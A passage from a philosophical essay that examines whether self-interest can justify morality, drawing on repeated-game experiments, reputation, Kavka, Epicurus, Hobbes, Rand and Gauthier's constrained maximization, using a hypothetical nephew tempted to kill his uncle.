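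In one set of these experiments, where games had a 75 percent chance of continuing, the estimated share of players who always defected rose with the temptation. It was zero when the temptation was about 3.2 on the scale of the households' table, 11 percent at about 4.3, and 66 percent at about 8. The loss from being cheated also rose, so the temptation was not the only cause. Cooperation could have been an equilibrium in all these games, though only barely at a temptation of 8.

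Players who cooperated rarely did so regardless of what their partner did. Three strategies (always defecting, Grim and Tit for Tat) accounted for most play in 15 of the 17 treatments in which researchers had identified strategies. These results fit the claim that people reciprocate, although someone may play Tit for Tat out of fairness rather than calculation.

Luck also affects cooperation. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their last one had opened by cooperating. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2021), in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games*, reanalyzed the pooled data and found that the length of the early games, which chance determined, substantially affected cooperation in later ones. Two equally selfish groups might therefore develop very different habits.

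Games with a known last round are a harder test for reciprocity. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and then ran their own at New York University. Their students played 20 or 30 games of either four or eight rounds, with a new partner for each game. On the households' scale, a player who cheated a cooperator earned 5 in the easy version and 8 in the hard one.

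In the short, hard games, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20 percent. In the long, easy games it rose to nearly 90 percent, the opposite of what backward induction predicts. After the first ten games, last-round cooperation was rare in every version. In the long, easy games, the round in which cooperation most often broke down also moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Players seemed to be learning to cooperate up to a certain round and then cheat, a little sooner than they expected their partners to. Embrey and colleagues estimated how each player learned and used those estimates to simulate a thousand games. In the simulations, first-round cooperation in the long, easy games was still above 80 percent and slowly falling, while in the other versions it quickly fell below 10 percent.

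Mao, Suri and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of long experience by having 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays. Over the first several days, players began defecting earlier in the game, but the timing stabilized after about a week. The researchers classified about 40 percent of the players as "resilient cooperators" who resisted the trend toward earlier defection. In *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018) also find the evidence for a gradual decline in cooperation unconvincing.

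Resilient cooperators benefit everyone, including calculating egoists, but they are not clearly evidence that self-interest supports cooperation, since some of them may cooperate because they think they should. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (2021), Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play repeated games against computer opponents, which gain nothing from kindness, and still found that some players had a persistent bias towards cooperation.

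All these experiments use small stakes. The students in Embrey and colleagues' experiment were paid between $12 and $35. Nobody can run an experiment in which someone could gain a fortune at the cost of a life, but both the threshold and the laboratory results indicate that higher temptations make cooperation harder to sustain.

### Strangers and reputations

Reciprocity between two people works because the victim of a wrong can respond later. But many victims are strangers the wrongdoer will never see again, and a murder victim cannot respond at all. A recent simulation indicates how selfish people would fare if nobody remembered anything. In *Morality*, a preliminary draft, Studtmann, Gouri Suresh and Wiedenbeck (2024) paired agents who followed different moral theories in single games with no past or future. For each pairing they generated 100,000 random games with two players and two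 choices, a class that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

The model starts with five theories. Selfish agents maximize their own payoff, utilitarians the average payoff, and empathetic agents the other player's. Kantians choose whatever would be best if both players did it, and "maxi-min" agents consider only the worse-off player. Theories can also be combined, and an agent with a combined theory can choose which of its component theories to act on. The abstract counts 32 theories, but the five and all their combinations make 31. *Angels and devils on our shoulders* (Gouri Suresh and Studtmann, 2025) is a separate paper that sets out this way of modeling moral choice.

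No theory beat selfishness in a direct contest, but selfish agents did well only when they could exploit unselfish ones. Two selfish agents together earned only about 60 percent of the maximum possible, while two agents who combined utilitarianism with Kantianism earned 94.5 percent.

This affects how many selfish agents a mixed population can support. On the draft's scale, a Kantian earned about 33 against any selfish or Kantian opponent, while a selfish agent earned 50 against a Kantian but only 28 against another selfish agent. So a Kantian who enters a wholly selfish population earns more than the selfish agents do. As Kantians become more common, selfish agents have more of them to exploit, and the two types earn the same once a quarter of the population is Kantian. Only eight of the 31 theories could establish themselves in this way, and all eight included Kantianism. The most successful,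 which let agents choose between Kantian and selfish reasoning, held 60 percent of the population.

Selfishness thus survived alongside every rival. To that extent the simulation supports the knave, who also does best among people unlike him. It does not test reciprocity, because agents could not punish each other later. The method also assumes that each player knows which theory the other follows, which real strangers would have to find out.

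When two people will not meet again, the usual remedy is reputation. If A attacks B, household C hears of it and refuses to trade with A. This can work even if B is unable to retaliate or is dead, so reputation can deter murder, which reciprocity between two people cannot do. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models of how this works in large populations, and emphasizes that it depends on who deals with whom, what they know about one another, and which rewards and punishments they can use. C must hear about the attack, believe the report and find it worthwhile to shun A, even if A is a good customer. Others have to give C a reason to do that, perhaps by shunning C if it keeps trading with A.

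### Kavka's reconciliation project

In "The Reconciliation Project" (1984), the American philosopher Gregory Kavka asked how much of morality self-interest could justify. He relied on two kinds of sanction. External sanctions come from other people and include legal punishment, retaliation, a bad reputation and the loss of partners who no longer trust the wrongdoer. Internal sanctions come from the wrongdoer's own mind and include guilt, shame and the loss of the satisfaction people take in living up to their standards.

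Internal sanctions are supposed to deal with the cases that external ones miss. In the earlier arithmetic, the nephew never gained by killing his uncle if his remorse was as bad for him as the inheritance was good. Kavka thought that most people have a conscience they cannot switch off when it becomes inconvenient, and that this does much to reconcile their duties with their interests.

However, it's not clear that a person could have these feelings while believing that morality is grounded in self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism suggests that guilt may presuppose a desire to do what is right, beyond any concern for oneself. Southwood's objection to contractarianism also applies here, because a nephew who thought prison was the only reason not to kill would have nothing to feel guilty about. His conscience can protect his uncle only if he already thinks,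 or at least feels, that there is some other reason. A defender may answer that such feelings come from upbringing and survive whatever theory a person later adopts, which is plausible for many people. But then the uncle's safety depends on the nephew not feeling as his theory says he should.

Kavka did not claim that morality and self-interest could be completely reconciled. He conceded that no appeal to sanctions will move a man who has no conscience and can escape detection. He also conceded that the reconciliation does not cover the duty to give up one's life, or the duties that a powerful and secure group owes to people too weak to help or harm it. Reciprocity cannot support the duty to give up one's life because it makes up for a loss only later. Someone who keeps an inconvenient promise benefits when others come to trust him, but a soldier who dies for his comrades does not live to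 benefit.

The Stanford entry points out that self-interest also ranks duties differently. Somebody might benefit more from paying to refurbish the local opera house than from sending the money to famine victims, since the opera's supporters are in a position to show their gratitude. If duties rest on self-interest, that person's stronger duty is to help the opera.

Kavka answered partly by taking a less gloomy view of human motives. He later described predominant egoism, the view that people rarely act unselfishly, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the benefit large, or when the benefit goes to friends, family or favorite causes. Such people will make some sacrifices that are not in their own interest, so moral rules need not depend entirely on external sanctions. But these sacrifices rest on concern for others, which a defender of premise 1 counts as a reason only if it benefits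 the person who has it.

### Whom reciprocity protects

Reciprocity protects the uncle only if the nephew expects further dealings with him or with people who will know what he did. Those people must be able to observe the killing, or suspect it strongly enough to act. The nephew must care about next year as well as next week, and somebody must be able and willing to punish him. Ordinary life in a settled town meets all these conditions fairly well, which is one reason businessmen who detest each other can trade for decades. The conditions tend to fail together when a victim is isolated. The uncle has no visitors, so nobody sees how he dies, and anyone who might avenge him doesn't know he was killed.

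Even where all the conditions hold, reciprocity can fail to protect neighbors who have attacked. Under Grim, household B keeps the peace only with neighbors who have never attacked it. After a single attack, B no longer has any reason to refrain from attacking the offender. Tit for Tat restores peace once the offender has kept the peace for one round, but until then it also answers an attack with an attack.

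Most people think the rule against killing also protects wrongdoers. It permits self-defense, and some people think it permits execution, but a burglar asleep in his own bed has the same claim not to be killed as anyone else. Suppose the uncle had once swindled the nephew out of his father's savings. A nephew who spared him only in return for past good treatment would have less reason to spare him, and if he followed Grim he would have none. He might also be wrong about the swindle. Two families who each believe the other struck first can both follow Tit for Tat and kill each other for generations.

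The defender can reply that reciprocity need not be this crude. A town could forbid its members to kill even proven offenders and shun anyone who did, and the folk theorem implies that such a rule could be stable among sufficiently patient people. But the theorem is no reason to prefer this rule to a harsher one. In early medieval England anybody could lawfully kill an outlaw, and a community of patient, self-interested people could sustain that rule just as well.

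## Keeping a rule because exceptions are hard to recognize

The nephew at the bedside believes that nobody will ever find out. Someone who defends grounding moral values in self-interest can accept that murder sometimes benefits the murderer and still deny premise 3, that the agent can recognize when it does. If nobody can tell in advance which murders would benefit them, the sensible policy may be never to murder.

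### Why a wrongdoer can never be sure

The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, held that a good life is a pleasant one and that the greatest pleasure is freedom from pain and anxiety. In *Principal Doctrines*, he describes justice as a pact people make not to harm one another or be harmed. He thinks injustice is bad only because the wrongdoer fears the people whose job is to punish him. Someone who secretly breaks the pact may escape notice countless times, but he cannot be sure until he dies that he will never be caught.

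Modern police work has given this warning more force. Joseph DeAngelo murdered thirteen people in California between 1975 and 1986. Police arrested him in 2018 after comparing DNA from his crimes with the DNA of distant relatives on a genealogy website. But he had lived in freedom for more than thirty years by then, and nobody knows how much he worried about being caught.

For Epicurus, the wrongdoer's fear is a harm in addition to the punishment, and he suffers it even if nobody ever catches him. But people can be uncertain without being afraid. Nobody can be certain of surviving a drive to the shops, yet few people worry about it. If the nephew's fear is in proportion to the danger, a small danger will frighten him only a little.

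Epicurus could answer that even a little fear outweighs the inheritance, which is worth very little. He taught that the wealth people naturally need is limited and easy to get, and that the desire for more rests on groundless opinion. A nephew who already has food, shelter and friends would therefore give up some peace of mind for almost nothing. This answer depends on accepting Epicurus's account of a good life, and it is in effect an objection to premise 2, since it implies that the gain from murder is smaller. It is also less convincing when someone kills for something he needs, such as food in a famine.

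Ancient critics thought Epicurus had conceded too much. The Christian writer Clement of Alexandria, quoted on the website EpicureanFriends, reports Epicurus as saying that a wise man would not do wrong for gain because he could not persuade himself that he would escape detection. Clement concludes that such a man would do wrong if he knew he would escape. Plutarch, in *Adversus Coloten*, treats Epicurus's reluctance to give a simple answer about secret lawbreaking as a confession that he would break the law but would rather not admit it.

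Modern scholars have been more sympathetic to Epicurus. *The Justice of the Epicurean Wise Man* argues that hostile critics misrepresented him, and that his wise man will not commit injustice secretly or openly. *Moral Psychology* (2024), a chapter of a book on Epicurean justice, argues that Epicureans could break a law if obeying it was useless and breaking it had no bad consequences. Epicurus also held that a law that does not benefit the community is not just. If his hesitation was about useless laws, he might not have hesitated about murder.

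In *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, Asmis (2024) interprets the Epicurean virtue of justice as an unfailing disposition to keep such pacts. She argues that keeping any one pact brings a particular benefit, while keeping them all without fail brings freedom from distress. That would explain why a wise man makes no exceptions, since a single secret may be enough to spoil his peace of mind. But secrets trouble some people less than others, and Clement's question still applies to anyone who could keep a secret comfortably.

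### Hobbes's reply to the Foole

The Foole thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes first answers that an act that foreseeably tends to a man's destruction is unreasonable, even if some accident turns it to his benefit. A man who bets his house on a horse has made a bad decision even if the horse wins. The Foole therefore cannot prove his case by pointing to murderers who prospered.

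Hobbes then argues that in a state of war nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs allies. Someone who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Others will let him join or stay in their society only if they fail to see the danger, and he cannot reasonably rely on such mistakes for his safety. Hobbes argues similarly that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to seize a crown, and that if he does, he teaches others to depose him in the same way.

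This reply is weaker against someone who breaks covenants secretly. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* objects that Hobbes wrongly treats breaking a rule as a public announcement. Fraudsters make a living by counting on other people's mistakes, and the nephew can count on his uncle's doctor to make one. Vanderschraaf's everyday examples of nearly invisible wrongdoers include a masked robber on a dark street and someone shopping with a stolen credit card number. He suggests that they may not always be able to hide, so they have to consider how others will treat them once they can't. That gives people more reason to avoid a career of fraud than to avoid a single murder.

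According to Zenzinger, Gauthier complains that a person who keeps agreements for their long-run benefits shows "no real constraint". Such a person resembles the Foole but looks further ahead. Hobbes similarly holds that an unjust man does not become just by refraining from wrong out of fear, because his will still follows "the apparent benefit of what he is to do". A just man has a rarer quality, a scorn for owing his contentment to fraud. By that standard, a nephew who spares his uncle only because he fears the police is guiltless but not just.

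### When a fixed rule beats case-by-case judgment

Darwall (2008), in *Philosophy 433*, a set of lecture notes, considers two interpretations of Hobbes's reply. On the first, a person should do whatever has the best expected result for him, and Hobbes claims that this never means breaking a covenant, even if breaking one sometimes turns out well. The second comes from Kavka, who reads Hobbes as a rule egoist, someone who thinks people should follow the rules that it is in their interest to follow, even when breaking one would benefit them more on a particular occasion. When the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, it may be wiser to adopt a rule, such as keeping every covenant that does not endanger one's life, than to judge each case separately. Darwall compares judging case by case to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has very many chambers.

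Some arithmetic shows when this is good advice. Let *G* be what an agent gains from a wrong that nobody detects, *L* what the agent loses on detection, and *p* the chance of detection. The wrong is worth

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*

to the agent, which is more than zero only when

*p* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose a bookkeeper could steal $10,000, but being caught would cost her $990,000 in lost earnings, legal fees and time in prison. Stealing is in her interest only if the chance of being caught is below 10,000/1,000,000, or 1 percent.

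Now suppose that she has 100 opportunities to steal over her career. Ten are perfectly safe, and each of the other 90 carries a 20 percent chance of detection. She judges nine in ten of each kind correctly, so she recognizes nine of the safe ones and mistakes nine of the risky ones for safe. If she steals on all 18 occasions that look safe, her average chance of detection is 10 percent, ten times the threshold, and each theft costs her $90,000 on average. She would do much better never to steal, even though she would pass up ten safe thefts.

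Her mistakes do so much damage because she acts only on opportunities that look safe, and these include every risky one whose danger she has badly underestimated. To gain by relying on her own judgment, she would have to mistake fewer than one in 190 risky opportunities for safe ones.

The table compares the bookkeeper with the nephew, whose inheritance was worth 100 and who would lose 1,000 by going to prison. The last row doubles the inheritance. Instead of one nephew with 100 opportunities, we can imagine 100 nephews with one each, with the same mix of safe and risky nights and the same skill at recognizing the safe ones. The figures leave out remorse.

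| Gain if undetected | Loss if detected | The wrong pays if the chance of detection is below | Judgment beats the rule if the share of risky occasions mistaken for safe is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% | 1 in 190 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% | 1 in 12 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 16.7% | 1 in 2 |

A fixed rule is therefore best for people who have much to lose and little to gain, which describes most people most of the time. As the prize grows, the agent can make more mistakes and still benefit from breaking the rule. If the estate were worth more than 250, the nephews would gain on average by killing even on the risky nights. Reciprocity also failed when the prize was large enough.

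In Kavka's reading, people in Hobbes's world also care more about avoiding disaster than about their average gain. If the bookkeeper somehow found 100 thefts that each carried only a 0.5 percent chance of detection, each would be worth $5,000 to her on average, but attempting them all would give her a 39 percent chance of ruin. Anyone determined to avoid ruin would refuse. However, most people think it reasonable to drive, even though driving carries about a one in a hundred chance of death over an American lifetime. The nephew may think the risk of a single murder with a small chance of detection is more like the risk of driving than that of a career of theft.

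### Ayn Rand and the prudent predator

In *The Objectivist Ethics* (1961), the novelist Ayn Rand defended egoism as a matter of principle. She argued that only living things can have values, because only they face the alternative of existing or ceasing to exist, and that each organism's own life is the standard of what is good for it. Plants and animals act automatically to stay alive, but human beings have to discover what their lives require. They can do this only by reasoning with concepts, because they cannot learn it from what they perceive or feel at a given moment. In her view, a person who judged each situation by how it looked at the time would be trying to live as an animal does.

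Critics of Rand answer with a character they call the prudent predator, who resembles Hume's sensible knave but is willing to kill as well as steal.

Rand answers that the predator is wrong about his interests. In a passage on the Ayn Rand Institute's website, she writes that a robber's evil lies in what he takes to be his interest, not in pursuing it, because he wants to live "on a subhuman level". She also calls people who live by force or fraud parasites, since they survive on what their victims produce. Tara Smith, an American philosopher who defends Rand in *Ayn Rand's Normative Ethics*, calls Rand's ideal person a "virtuous egoist". Defenders of this ideal often add that exceptions have consequences nobody can predict. A fraud needs further lies to cover it, and its perpetrator has to fear honest and observant people, who would otherwise be the most useful to him.

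In *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, the philosopher Michael Huemer objects that Rand changes her standard partway through the argument. She begins with life, meaning not being dead, and later appeals to the life "proper to a rational being", which excludes theft. A thief who survives has met the first standard. To use the second, Rand needs an independent account of what life is proper to a rational being, and Huemer argues that she never gives one. He also separates two readings of her claim that people need reason to survive. It is plausible that somebody who is mostly irrational will probably die, but that doesn't show that everybody must be rational all the time. The prudent predator is rational nearly all the time by Rand's standards, and he would say that he is rational when he steals too.

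The argument about untraceable consequences is a better answer to the predator, because it explains why a man who plans to cheat whenever it looks safe will probably do badly. But it is less convincing about a single crime committed for an inheritance, after which the heir would only have to grieve in public and sign for the estate.

Huemer also asks whether it would be right to torture and kill 500 people for a net benefit worth a dime. Egoists who reply that this could never be in anyone's interest are disputing the example, because a net benefit already accounts for everything the killer would lose. They may be right that no such case will ever arise, but they still need to explain what would be wrong with the killings if one did.

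Rand's ethics also depends on the choice to live. According to Cato Unbound's *Instrumentalist Egoism* (2010), she held that rational ethics tells a man which principles to follow if he makes that choice, and that if he doesn't, "nature will take its course". This seems to give a man who intends to kill his family and then himself little reason not to do it. He doesn't need to judge whether he will get away with it, because he has no future to protect.

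### Uncertainty about one's future self

Epicurus and Hobbes focused on whether a wrongdoer can escape punishment by other people. Marcus Arvan, in *Derivation of Morality from Prudence* (2020), focuses more on whether a wrongdoer knows what he will care about later. Even someone certain to escape punishment might regret his crime for the rest of his life.

Arvan observes that people sometimes badly want to know whether they will regret a decision, such as buying a house or lying to their boss. They can't know, because they don't know which of many possible people they will become. A selfish man may remain selfish, or he may change as Saint Augustine did and devote himself to others. Arvan proposes acting only on aims that one's present self and every possible future self could agree to share. Some of those selves care only about themselves, while others care about other people or about every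 creature that can feel. Arvan argues that an agreement fair to all of them will also be fair to everyone they might care about.

Arvan works out what they would agree to by adapting an idea of the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what position they would have in it. Arvan's agent chooses without knowing what he will come to care about, and may not bet on probabilities. Two of the four principles Arvan derives are ideals of minimizing coercion and helping those who need and want help. The principles would clearly rule out killing the uncle.

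This argument applies even to Plato's shepherd, who can't be sure that he will never grieve for the king.

However, the possibility of regret does not by itself make killing imprudent. If the nephew has a 1 percent risk of detection and feels no remorse at the time, the murder has an expected value of 89 to him. Suppose a later change of heart would be as bad for him as prison, a loss of 1,000. He would still expect to gain unless the chance of such a change was above about 9 percent, and a callous man of seventy might reasonably think it was lower.

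Arvan's ban on betting blocks this calculation, but prudent people do consider probabilities. A couple who buy a house know that they might come to hate it, and they buy it anyway if that seems unlikely. It is also hard to see how every possible self could agree, since one of the nephew's possible selves is old and poor and regrets sparing his uncle. Arvan reports that critics of his earlier work raised similar doubts on both points.

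His answer draws on a theory that prudent people typically come to see wrongdoing as a risk that is never worth taking, because the regret might be severe, and stop weighing that risk against the gains in each case. This plausibly describes many sensible adults, and it is a good attitude to teach a child, who doesn't yet know what kind of person he will become. But the fact that prudent people typically think this way doesn't show that it would be imprudent for an unusual person to do otherwise.

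### The charge of rule worship

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart accused some utilitarians of "rule worship" because they told people to follow rules in order to produce the most happiness, even when breaking them would clearly produce more. Rule egoists face the same charge. If the nephew's only reason for having a rule against killing is that it protects him from his own mistakes, why should he follow it on a night when he is not making one? If he may break the rule whenever a case is clearly safe, he is back to judging case by case, but if he may not, he is giving up a benefit for the sake of a rule meant only to benefit him.

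Rule egoists can reply that a case only ever looks clearly safe, and that the rule exists because such appearances are misleading. Pilots flying in cloud learn to trust their instruments over their own sense of which way is up, because that sense fails in cloud without their noticing. It would be wrong to accuse them of rule worship. Similarly, the bookkeeper should not trust her feeling that a theft is safe, because half of the thefts that feel safe to her are not.

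This reply works when an agent knows that his judgment is poor, but sometimes the evidence about detection is good. The nephew put his risk of being caught at 1 percent, and even allowing for remorse, he stood to gain at any risk below about 5.5 percent. The reply works in his case only if the true risk is more than five times his estimate. He may well be that wrong, but he needs some reason to think so.

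Kavka considered a rule with an exception for "platinum opportunities", in which the gain is enormous and detection almost impossible. He conceded that it might benefit a person more than strict obedience. But anyone who adopted it would lose the satisfaction of being genuinely moral, and would risk seeing platinum opportunities where there were none. Since real ones are very rare, Kavka thought that looking for them was probably not worthwhile. That is a good reason not to search, but it gives the nephew no reason to ignore an opportunity that arose while he was nursing his uncle. He also cannot count on the satisfaction of being genuinely moral if he believes that morality is only a way of protecting himself.

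Even if rule egoists are right that people judge their opportunities badly, this does not make potential victims safe. A murderer who wrongly thinks he will escape still kills his victim. Zenzinger similarly argues that if I am afraid you believe you can get away with cheating me, I have reason not to make an agreement with you, whether or not your belief is true. The difficulty of recognizing exceptions protects the uncle only if his nephew knows about it, remembers it on Saturday night and trusts the rule more than his own judgment of the situation.

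Darwall describes a man who is convinced that breaking a particular contract would be best for him, and also that being someone who always keeps contracts is best for him. Rule egoists tell him to keep the contract. To justify this without appealing to his ignorance, they would have to show that a good reason to become a certain kind of person is also a reason to act like that person when doing so is against his interests. Gauthier set out to show this.

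Without such an argument, the rule protects other people only as long as the agent doesn't know enough to break it safely. Most people don't know enough. But if the nephew were a pathologist who knew which murders other doctors miss, he would have weaker reasons to spare his uncle, although his uncle's life would matter just as much.

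## Choosing a character instead of an act: Gauthier's argument and its critics

Gauthier accepts that cheating sometimes benefits the cheat, and that the cheat can sometimes know it. He objects to premise 4 of the fragility argument because it assumes that a rational person weighs each act separately. He thinks people should ask which disposition, or settled way of making choices, is best for them to have, and then act as someone with that disposition would.

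Suppose a jeweler wants a business partner and is a good judge of character. One applicant would steal a diamond whenever he was sure nobody would miss it. Another would never steal from a partner who dealt fairly with her. The jeweler picks the second applicant, who makes a good living for twenty years while passing up several safe chances to steal. The first applicant would have taken every one of those chances, but he never gets them because the jeweler didn't choose him.

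### Two kinds of maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) calls the dishonest applicant a straightforward maximizer, someone who always chooses the act that benefits them most. The honest applicant is a constrained maximizer, someone disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition, even when cheating would bring a greater benefit.

A constrained maximizer doesn't cooperate with everybody. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, explains that Gauthier's definition has two parts. A constrained maximizer is prepared to join an arrangement if, were everyone to keep to it, she would do no worse than if nobody cooperated and would get close to her fair share of the benefits. But she actually does her part only if she expects to do better than if nobody cooperated, given how likely the others are to do theirs. In the two-household example, A gets 3 if both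 keep the peace, 0 if only A does and 1 if both attack. If A is a constrained maximizer, it keeps the peace when it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do so. A straightforward maximizer would attack however likely B was to keep the peace.

This differs from the reciprocity of repeated games. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, notes that both kinds of maximizer may play Tit for Tat while the game goes on. In the last round of a game of known length, only the constrained maximizer cooperates, provided she expects the other player to be like her. A constrained maximizer in the nephew's position would keep his promise to look after his uncle even on the last night.

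Gauthier insists that constrained maximization is not straightforward maximization "in its most effective disguise". A constrained maximizer sometimes keeps an agreement knowing that she would do better by breaking it. As McClennen explains, she gains because people offer her deals that they would never offer a known cheat.

A constrained maximizer can treat honest and dishonest partners differently only if she can deal with them separately. In *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, Uzan-Milofsky (2006) imagines Olympic athletes who agree not to take steroids. One of them suspects that a single rival will cheat. He can't take steroids against that rival and stay clean against the others, so suspecting one cheat may be enough to make him break the agreement with everybody. Uzan-Milofsky also asks how anyone could stop a straightforward maximizer from using a road or a lighthouse, and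 what that would cost.

### How well people must read one another

In an earlier version of his argument, Gauthier assumed that people's dispositions were transparent, so that everyone could see who was a cheat. His conclusion then follows easily, because constrained maximizers cooperate only with one another and a straightforward maximizer never finds a victim. If people were opaque, so that nobody could tell the two kinds apart, a straightforward maximizer would do better, since others would treat him as they treat honest people and he could also cheat them.

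According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier revised the argument after Parfit pointed out how much it assumed. In *Morals by Agreement* he supposes that people are translucent, meaning others can read their characters better than chance but not perfectly. He then works out how readable people have to be for the argument to work.

Let the payoff be 1 for cheating a cooperator, *u′* for mutual cooperation, *u″* for no cooperation, and 0 for cooperating with a cheat. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, and let *p* be the chance that two of them who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for one of her own kind while he correctly identifies her, so that he can cheat her.

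A constrained maximizer can expect *u″* from any meeting in which nobody cooperates. Her expected payoff is higher than *u″* because she may meet and recognize someone like herself, and lower because she may meet a cheat and trust him. It comes to

*u″* + *rp*(*u′* − *u″*) − (1 − *r*)*qu″*.

A straightforward maximizer never cooperates, but he sometimes cheats a constrained maximizer. His expected payoff is

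*u″* + *rq*(1 − *u″*).

The constrained maximizer does better if her payoff is larger than his. Rearranging the terms gives the condition

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u″*)/(*u′* − *u″*) + (1 − *r*)*u″*/(*r*(*u′* − *u″*)).

The first term on the right is large when cheating brings far more benefit than cooperating. The second is large when cheats are common or when being cheated is much worse than not cooperating at all.

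If *u′* is 2/3 and *u″* is 1/3, the condition becomes *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. The table gives the minimum *p*/*q* for these payoffs and for the two households, with the households' payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the last column, an attacker gains 50 and the victim loses 50.

| Share of constrained maximizers | *u′* = 2/3, *u″* = 1/3 | Households, attack worth 5 | Households, attack worth 50 |
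|---|---|---|---|
| **90 percent** | 2.1 | 2.1 | 27 |
| **50 percent** | 3 | 2.5 | 50 |
| **10 percent** | 11 | 6.5 | 254 |

Since *p* can't be more than 1, cheats must succeed less than a third of the time if the ratio is 3, and less than 2 percent of the time if it is 50. Large prizes therefore cause trouble for Gauthier's argument, as they did for reciprocity, because someone who could gain a fortune by killing others will be trusted only if they can judge his character very easily.

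*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) finds a mistake in a version of the argument that Gauthier gave before *Morals by Agreement*. He reasoned that a constrained maximizer must do better than a straightforward maximizer because she has some chance of cooperating and a straightforward maximizer has none. But her gains from cooperation also have to outweigh her losses to cheats. The same paper adds that people must not only be good at reading one another but also know how good the others are, and know that the others know it. The jeweler's good judgment does not give an applicant a reason to be honest if the applicant thinks the jeweler is easily fooled.

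The formula also treats the share of constrained maximizers as fixed while one person decides. Franssen, in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning therefore applies only to a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational people face each other, each has to consider what the other will choose. Franssen concludes that both will choose constrained maximization only in special circumstances.

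### How well people do read one another

Psychologists and economists can study whether people are readable enough. The economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan ran the best-known experiment, reported in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993). Their volunteers talked in groups of three for half an hour. They then went to separate rooms, where each played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted what the others would do. Two cooperators got $2 each, and two cheats got $1 each. If only one player cheated, the cheat got $3 and the cooperator got nothing.

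The players cooperated 74 percent of the time. Their predictions that someone would cooperate were right 81 percent of the time, and their predictions that someone would cheat were right 57 percent of the time. Random guesses that someone would cheat would have been right only 26 percent of the time, so the players had learned something about each other from half an hour of conversation.

These payoffs are in the same proportions as in the first column of the table, so we can compare the results with Gauthier's condition. Working backward from the percentages, players expected cooperation from 89 percent of the people who went on to cooperate, but also from 60 percent of those who went on to cheat. If constrained and straightforward maximizers passed as honest at these rates, *p*/*q* would be about 1.5. The players predicted better than chance, but not well enough to meet Gauthier's condition,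 which requires a ratio of about 2.4 when 74 percent of people cooperate and more than 2 even if nearly everybody is a constrained maximizer.

The comparison is rough, because the players had only just met, and someone who takes an extra dollar from a stranger in a laboratory may be honest with his friends. But the players could also talk about the game before it began, which favored accurate predictions. In *We Can See Inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) likewise found that people could predict each other's choices after a face-to-face conversation when they knew in advance that they would be playing. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) told student volunteers about the game only after they had finished talking, and found that their predictions about one another were no better than chance. This may mean that people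 can sense what someone intends to do in a particular game, especially if they have discussed it, but can't sense the general disposition, whose visibility Gauthier's argument depends on.

Faces seem to reveal less than conversations. Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) paid students for correctly judging from photographs which strangers were trustworthy. They reported in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* that the students' judgments were unrelated to how the strangers had behaved.

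Research on lying is discouraging too. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies with more than 24,000 judges in total. The judges correctly told lies from truths 54 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They believed 61 percent of true statements and 53 percent of lies, a ratio of less than 1.2.

Most of these judges were listening to strangers and could not check what they heard. For *How People Really Detect Lies*, Park, Levine and colleagues (2002) asked people how they had discovered a lie in ordinary life. Most had relied on other people's reports, physical evidence or a later confession, and hardly any had discovered the lie just from how the liar behaved at the time. A jeweler will therefore learn more about an applicant by asking his previous employers than by watching how he behaves.

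That helps Gauthier somewhat, since it doesn't matter to his argument how people find out who is trustworthy. However, it makes the argument depend again on reputation, which covers only what somebody has seen a person do. The uncle has known his nephew since childhood and has plenty of evidence that he pays his debts and keeps small promises, but he has never seen how his nephew acts when alone with a helpless man and a fortune at stake.

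### People who hide their character well

Gauthier's *p* and *q* are averages, and some people are much harder to read than others. Bond and DePaulo returned to their data in *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008) and found that judges differed little in their ability to detect lies, while speakers differed a good deal in how honest they seemed. For people who look honest whether or not they are telling the truth, *q* is high. On Gauthier's own reasoning, they do better as straightforward maximizers, even though they are the people the rest of us most need to be honest.

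According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier hoped that this problem would shrink over time. Constrained maximizers have an interest in learning to recognize one another and avoid cheats, and the better they get at it, the more they gain from cooperation. But cheats have just as strong an interest in learning to hide, and it's not obvious who would win.

There are also more than two dispositions to choose from. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson described an agent who cooperates only with people who would otherwise refuse to cooperate, and cheats those who would cooperate anyway. In any population that includes unconditional cooperators, this agent does better than a constrained maximizer, because he gains by cheating them and loses no honest partners. He would cheat an uncle who would treat him well no matter what, while a constrained maximizer would not.

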